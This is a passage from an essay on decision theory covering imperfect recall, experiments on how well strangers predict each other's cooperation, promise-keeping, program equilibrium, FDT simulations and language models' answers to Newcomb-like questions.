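In game theory, a player has perfect recall if he remembers every situation he has faced and what he did in each. He has imperfect recall if he forgets some of this, and is absent-minded if he may not know whether he has already faced the present choice. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) draws the distinction with mechanised graphs, like those used to separate updateless CDT from FDT. In these graphs, a merely forgetful agent has a different decision rule for each decision, while an absent-minded agent has one rule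 with arrows to several decisions, as the driver's rule has to both exits.

Much of the later work is about how hard such games are to solve. A single player with perfect recall never needs to randomize, and backward induction can find his best plan. Without perfect recall, finding the best plan is often NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) identifies a new class of games that a computer can solve efficiently, but the class excludes games with absent-minded players. Imperfect-recall games with several players may also have no equilibrium, that is, no set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) reviews results showing that it can be hard to determine whether a given game has one.

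These games can model teams as well as forgetful individuals. Piccione and Rubinstein mention J. R. Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose members share its goals but can't tell each other everything they know. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) describes earlier research that used the equivalence between teams and forgetful players to study bidding in bridge, where partners want the same result but hold different cards. Designers of AI systems also have reason to study these games because, as *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) observes, human memory is hard to predict, but it is clear in the relevant cases what an artificial agent will and won't remember.

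Some theorists have doubted whether absent-mindedness makes sense within classical decision theory. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) argues for distinguishing the driver's story from the formal model used to describe it. On this view, the story contains no contradiction, and the trouble comes from a model that treats two points on the same journey as a single decision point.

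A better memory would help the driver, but it doesn't help every player. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes a two-player game in which restoring one player's memory leaves both players worse off. Someone who faces an opponent may therefore have a reason to forget, much as an EDT agent had a reason to pay for a cover over Newcomb's transparent boxes.

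## How well real people and programs can be read

Parfit's traveller gets home only if the driver can tell people who will pay from people who won't, and clones benefit from cooperating only if their choices match. Philosophers usually stipulate both conditions. Psychologists and economists have measured how well strangers predict each other, mostly in prisoners' dilemmas, and computer scientists have studied programs that read each other's code.

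### Half an hour with a stranger

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) ran the best-known experiment, in *The evolution of one-shot cooperation*. Students who had never met talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that each would then play a single prisoners' dilemma with each of the other two. A player got $3 for defecting alone, $2 for mutual cooperation, $1 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating alone. The 99 students chose whether to cooperate with each partner and predicted what that partner would do.

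*Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, a companion paper by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, explains how they kept such choices secret. Each student received a single payment that combined the results of both games with a random amount, so nobody could work out what a partner had done. In one version, students could promise to cooperate, but the experimenters warned them that the secrecy made promises unenforceable.

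In the prediction experiment, about 74 per cent of the choices were to cooperate. Students were right 81 per cent of the time when they expected a partner to cooperate and 57 per cent of the time when they expected a partner to defect. Overall they were right about 76 per cent of the time, barely better than the 74 per cent they would have scored by always predicting cooperation. But they did identify some defectors, which they could not have done with that strategy.

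From these percentages we can calculate how often students expected cooperation from each kind of partner, which is what matters to a hitchhiker. They expected it about 89 per cent of the time from partners who were going to cooperate, and about 60 per cent of the time from partners who were going to defect.

### Replications and a failure

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with two replications by other researchers and three of their own. In all six, people talked face to face for 10 to 30 minutes and knew that a game would follow, so anyone planning to defect had a reason to hide it.

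They measured accuracy with an odds ratio. A ratio of 2 means the odds of someone predicting cooperation are twice as high when the partner will cooperate as when the partner will defect. Random guessing gives a ratio of 1. The table shows their results for a 2002 study by Jeannette Brosig, for their own three studies, and for all six together.

| Study | Conversation | Predictions | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
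|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | Pairs, 10 minutes | 394 | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| New study 1 | Groups of 3 or 4, 25 minutes | 168 | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| New study 2 | Groups of 3, 30 minutes | 167 | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| New study 3 | Groups of 2 or 3, 10 to 20 minutes | 283 | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |
| All six studies | | | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) |

The pooled ratio is above chance, but the results vary between studies more than luck would explain. New study 1, which found no effect, had the largest groups, so each person had less time with each partner. New study 3 had the highest ratio in the table, but its players knew that their partners would learn what they had done, so unlike the hitchhiker, they had reputations to protect. Without that study, the pooled ratio is 1.99.

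The analysis left out people who announced that they would defect, because their partners always believed them. Participants expected too much cooperation. Sparks and colleagues suggest that this may be a sensible bias if meeting an occasional cheat does less harm than missing a good partner.

Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, found no ability to predict partners' choices when players learned about the game only after talking. They had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes and then explained the rules. Each player could keep $3 or give it to a partner, in which case the experimenters doubled it. Players gave the money away 66 per cent of the time. Players also earned a dollar for each correct guess about a partner's choice, and they got 109 of 206 right, when chance would have given them 108.

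Other students watched the conversations on video but did little better. Those who didn't know a game was coming got 228 of 409 guesses right, against 210 expected by chance, and those who did know got 213 of 411, against 207. Four gestures that earlier research had linked to untrustworthiness (crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face) did not predict who would defect. Manson and colleagues also found that players expected more cooperation from partners who scored higher for psychopathic traits, after allowing for the players' own choices. A driver who judged hitchhikers by their charm might therefore pick ones who wouldn't pay.

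The announced games are closer to the hitchhiker's case, because the driver asks the traveller for a promise and watches his face while he answers. Manson and colleagues object that letting players discuss their plans turns the task into detecting lies, but detecting a lie is all the driver needs to do unless the traveller is naive.

### Do strangers choose alike?

The same surprise game gives some evidence about how far people's choices match. Players seem to have used themselves as a guide to their partners. Of 204 guesses, 177 were the same as the guesser's own choice. (They guessed after choosing, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.)

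The players were much less like their partners than they supposed. Only about two thirds of their choices would have matched even if every correct guess came from a player who expected his partner to choose as he did, and every player who expected the opposite was wrong. With these payoffs, an EDT agent would cooperate only if the chance of a match were at least 75 per cent. Yet two thirds of the choices were cooperative, so many players either cared about their partners or overestimated how alike they were.

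### Good enough for the desert?

When the traveller's life is at stake, the driver has to be only about 1.001 times as likely to rescue a payer as a non-payer. If the driver rescues everyone she expects to pay and reads people as well as the students did in 1993, she rescues a payer with probability 0.89 and a non-payer with probability 0.60, a ratio of about 1.49.

The pooled result also passes. If the driver mistakes half of all non-payers for payers, an odds ratio of 2.19 means that she recognises 69 per cent of payers, so the ratio of the two rates is 1.37. At the bottom of the interval, she recognises 57 per cent and the ratio is 1.15.

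For Parfit's original traveller, who faces only an uncomfortable night, the ratio has to exceed 3 on the earlier figures for being a payer to be worthwhile, and no result in these experiments came close. Being a payer is worthwhile only if the fare is less than about a third of the rescue's value at the 1993 level of accuracy, or less than about 27 per cent at the pooled level.

But a driver who can calculate won't simply follow her first impression. Of the partners whom the 1993 students expected to defect, 43 per cent cooperated. That is well above the 20 per cent that made the trip worthwhile for the driver in the earlier example, so she would take everybody.

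If the cost of the trip is instead equally likely to be any amount up to the full fare, the driver would take about 77 per cent of payers and 66 per cent of non-payers. The expected value of being a payer would be about 766,000, compared with about 656,000 for a non-payer. So when a life is at stake, ordinary skill at reading people is enough to make it worth being a payer, provided the driver's decision is sometimes close.

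Gauthier's constrained maximizers need to read each other more accurately than this. With the payoffs used earlier, they must be more than twice as likely to cooperate with each other as to be exploited by a straightforward maximizer, even if nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer. If partners judge each other independently and as accurately as the 1993 students did, they are only about one and a half times as likely.

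A driver could also use statistics about groups. In the companion study's 267 games, Frank and colleagues found that economics students defected 60.4 per cent of the time and other students 38.8 per cent, so a driver who avoided economists would do better than chance. But such a rule, like judging travellers by their accents, gives an economist no reason to become a payer. The experiments on conversation are more relevant to him, because his intentions may show when he talks.

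It is puzzling that people's intentions show at all, since a defector who looked honest would do better than one who didn't. Manson and colleagues describe a theory, associated with Frank and the economist Jack Hirshleifer, on which sympathy and gratitude make people generous and also produce expressions that are hard to fake. They point out that a mutation that let defectors produce the same expressions easily would spread. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* discusses an arms race between the ability to see through others and the ability to deceive them. Such a race could end in a standoff, or one ability could get ahead. Modest accuracy that varies between studies is roughly what one would expect if neither had won.

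### Promises that nobody can enforce

Reading the traveller correctly is useful only if some travellers would pay. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested whether people keep their word when nobody can catch them breaking it. One player, Anna, could end the game with $5 each or trust the other player, Ben. If she trusted him, Ben could either take $14 and leave her nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave her $12 unless it landed on one. If Anna got nothing, she couldn't tell whether Ben had taken the $14 or rolled a one.

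When the players could not communicate, 44 per cent of those in Ben's position chose to roll. When they could first send a written message, which many used to make a promise, 67 per cent did. Rolling gives Anna $10 on average, so trusting is worthwhile if more than half would roll, which was true only with messages. Messages also raised the share of players in Anna's position who trusted their partner from 56 to 74 per cent.

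Christoph Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, asked whether people keep promises because they hate to disappoint others or because they have given their word. He used a similar game, but gave some players new partners after they had exchanged messages. The player who had to decide knew about the switch and could see whether someone else had made the new partner a promise. The partner did not know about the switch, and so had the same expectations as before. Players who had made a promise rolled about three quarters of the time for the person they had made it to, but only a little more than half of the time for a new partner who had received a promise from someone else.

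These results suggest that many people would pay the driver, partly because they had promised to. They don't show that such people are resolute choosers, because a conscience would produce the same behaviour. The sums were also small, since a player who rolled gave up $4.

The toxin puzzle would separate the explanations better, because nobody in it has received a promise. But experimenters would need a reliable way to detect whether someone intends, at midnight, to drink the toxin.

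### Programs that compare their code

A person's face is weak evidence of what they will do, but a program's code may show exactly what it will do. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who submit programs to play a game for them, where each program can read the other's code before it chooses. Two programs are in a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

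His solution to the prisoners' dilemma is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself:

1. Read the text of the other program.
2. If it is identical to this program's own text, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who both submit this program get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program finds a difference and defects, so the one who changed gets at most 1. Neither player therefore gains by changing, even though the game is played only once. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so players still need some way to settle on the better pair.

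CDT and EDT agree about this game. The text of the program a CDT agent submits will cause the other program to cooperate or defect, so the agent has an ordinary causal reason to submit the copying program if it expects the other player to submit it too. The clones' situation is different because neither can look at the other before choosing.

The program is also so strict that if one player adds a blank line, both programs defect, although they would otherwise behave in the same way. Later researchers designed programs that look for a proof that the other will cooperate, so programs with different texts can cooperate. People who hope to cooperate with others like themselves have a similar problem, since they must decide which differences matter.

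### What if players can rewrite their programs?

In an appendix to *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, Halperin objects that program equilibrium "sort of smuggles in an assumption of commitment power", because a player can't change his choice after submitting a program. As a test, Halperin imagines that a player could submit a program, let the other player read it, and then rewrite it.

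The result depends on whether the other program acts on the old text or the new one.

| When a player may rewrite | What the other program acts on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | The final text | Both can cooperate and get 3 |
| Only before the other program reads the text | The final text | Both can cooperate and get 3 |
| After the other program has read the text and fixed its choice | An old text | The rewriter would get 5, so the other player submits a defector and both get 1 |

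In the last case, the player who can rewrite his program is in the same position as the traveller in town. The other program has already cooperated because of what it read, so the rewriter gains 2 by replacing his program with one that defects. The other player can foresee this, and so submits a program that always defects. The rewriter's best reply is also to defect.

Halperin is therefore right that the equilibrium depends on commitment, but the middle case shows that players need to be unable to rewrite their programs only between the reading and the final choice. Halperin accepts that program equilibrium may be the right concept for some interactions, such as those between organisations that run on published code. He also notes that the economists Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes, who studied contracts that refer to other contracts, are explicit about the role of commitment.

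One of his readers replied that agents able to modify their own source code do have the power to commit. This is only partly true, because an agent that can install a rule may also be able to remove it. If the code controls all later changes, the other player can read it to check whether the agent will ever drop the rule. But if a human programmer can step in, the other player must also judge the programmer.

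FDT would make a difference only if the other player could also predict the rewriting. An FDT agent would then keep its cooperative program, while a CDT agent would still rewrite it after the prediction. Halperin's test therefore brings back the original dispute between the theories, which the rules of program equilibrium had removed.

### A simulated population

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* tests how well FDT agents do in a population where agents can partly read each other. The simulation has 10,000 agents of three types. Defectors stand in for CDT agents, Cooperators always cooperate, and FDT agents decide after receiving a signal of the other agent's type. The signal is right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise shows one of the other two types at random. An agent scores 7 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection, 10 for defecting alone and 1 for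 cooperating alone.

The FDT agents cooperate only with agents that look like FDT agents. If the three types start out equally common, FDT agents score an average of 6.8 in the first generation, Defectors 6.1 and Cooperators 3.1. In each generation, the simulation pairs the agents at random 100 times. It then copies 1 per cent of them, favouring those with high scores, removes another 1 per cent, mostly those with low scores, and gives 0.1 per cent a new type at random.

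FDT agents came to dominate the population. They also did well in six runs with random payoffs. With mutation, they eventually took over a population in which Defectors had started with a large majority, but without it, Defectors stayed about nine times as common.

FDT agents had an advantage only when the signal was accurate enough. At 60 per cent accuracy or below they always defected, and so did no better than Defectors. At about 65 per cent they took over. A short calculation explains this figure. Cooperating always costs an agent 3, and it gains 6 if the other is an FDT agent that has recognised it. Let f be the chance that an agent that looks like an FDT agent really is one, and p the accuracy of the signal. Cooperating is then worthwhile when

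6fp > 3

At the start, f equals p, so the accuracy has to be above 71 per cent. Once the Cooperators have died out and half of the remaining agents follow FDT, the requirement falls to 64 per cent.

This test is harder than it seems, because at 65 per cent accuracy the odds of looking like an FDT agent are almost nine times as high for real FDT agents as for Defectors. The corresponding odds ratio for the 1993 students was about 5.5, and the pooled ratio was 2.19. The simulation therefore doesn't support its author's suggestion that FDT is advantageous among people who can read each other only modestly well, at least with these payoffs.

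Another problem is that no agent in the simulation can fake its signal, which leaves out the arms race that makes the evolution of honesty hard to explain. Suppose that a Defector that looked like an FDT agent 90 per cent of the time entered a population of FDT agents. It would average 9.4, while the FDT agents averaged 6.7 with each other, so it would spread.

The result also does not favour FDT over every other way of arriving at the same behaviour. The simulation rewards agents for cooperating with those who look like them, so a constrained maximizer or a CDT agent that cared enough about agents like itself would also do well.

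Two other simulations have similar limits. In one, 3,000 agents face a predictor with transparent boxes containing 10,000 and 1,000. When the predictor was right 99 per cent of the time, FDT agents quickly replaced CDT agents. When the sums and the accuracy were set at random, FDT agents took over in three of six runs, with a lowest accuracy of 68.9 per cent among those three. But a predictor like the demon in Schwarz's "Newcomb's Revenge" would reverse the result.

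In the other, agents guess a number from 0 to 100 and do best if they come close to two thirds of the average guess. Some guess at random. With equal numbers of random, CDT and FDT agents, the CDT agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two thirds of the average. The CDT agents do worse because the program makes them ignore one another when they estimate the average. If they could predict each other's guesses, both groups would guess 20 and do equally well. CDT doesn't require an agent to ignore other people's guesses, only to treat them as independent of its own.

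### Language models

Questions about copies are becoming practical for language models, because a developer can run the same model many times. Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, tested models from several companies. Some questions had answers that all decision theorists would accept, and others asked for the model's view on problems where CDT and EDT disagree. The models differed considerably in their views, and those that did better on the uncontroversial questions tended to favour EDT. But the models were only giving written answers to hypothetical problems, and they might act differently when something depended on their choices. The models tested are also now old.

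Two exact copies of a language model may choose differently, because models usually select their words partly at random. If two copies receive the same question and each independently cooperates 80 per cent of the time, their choices will match 68 per cent of the time. But someone who knows the 80 per cent figure learns nothing about one copy's choice from the other's, just as one roll of the absent-minded driver's die doesn't help predict the next. To someone who doesn't know the figure, each choice is some evidence of it, and therefore of what the other copy will do.
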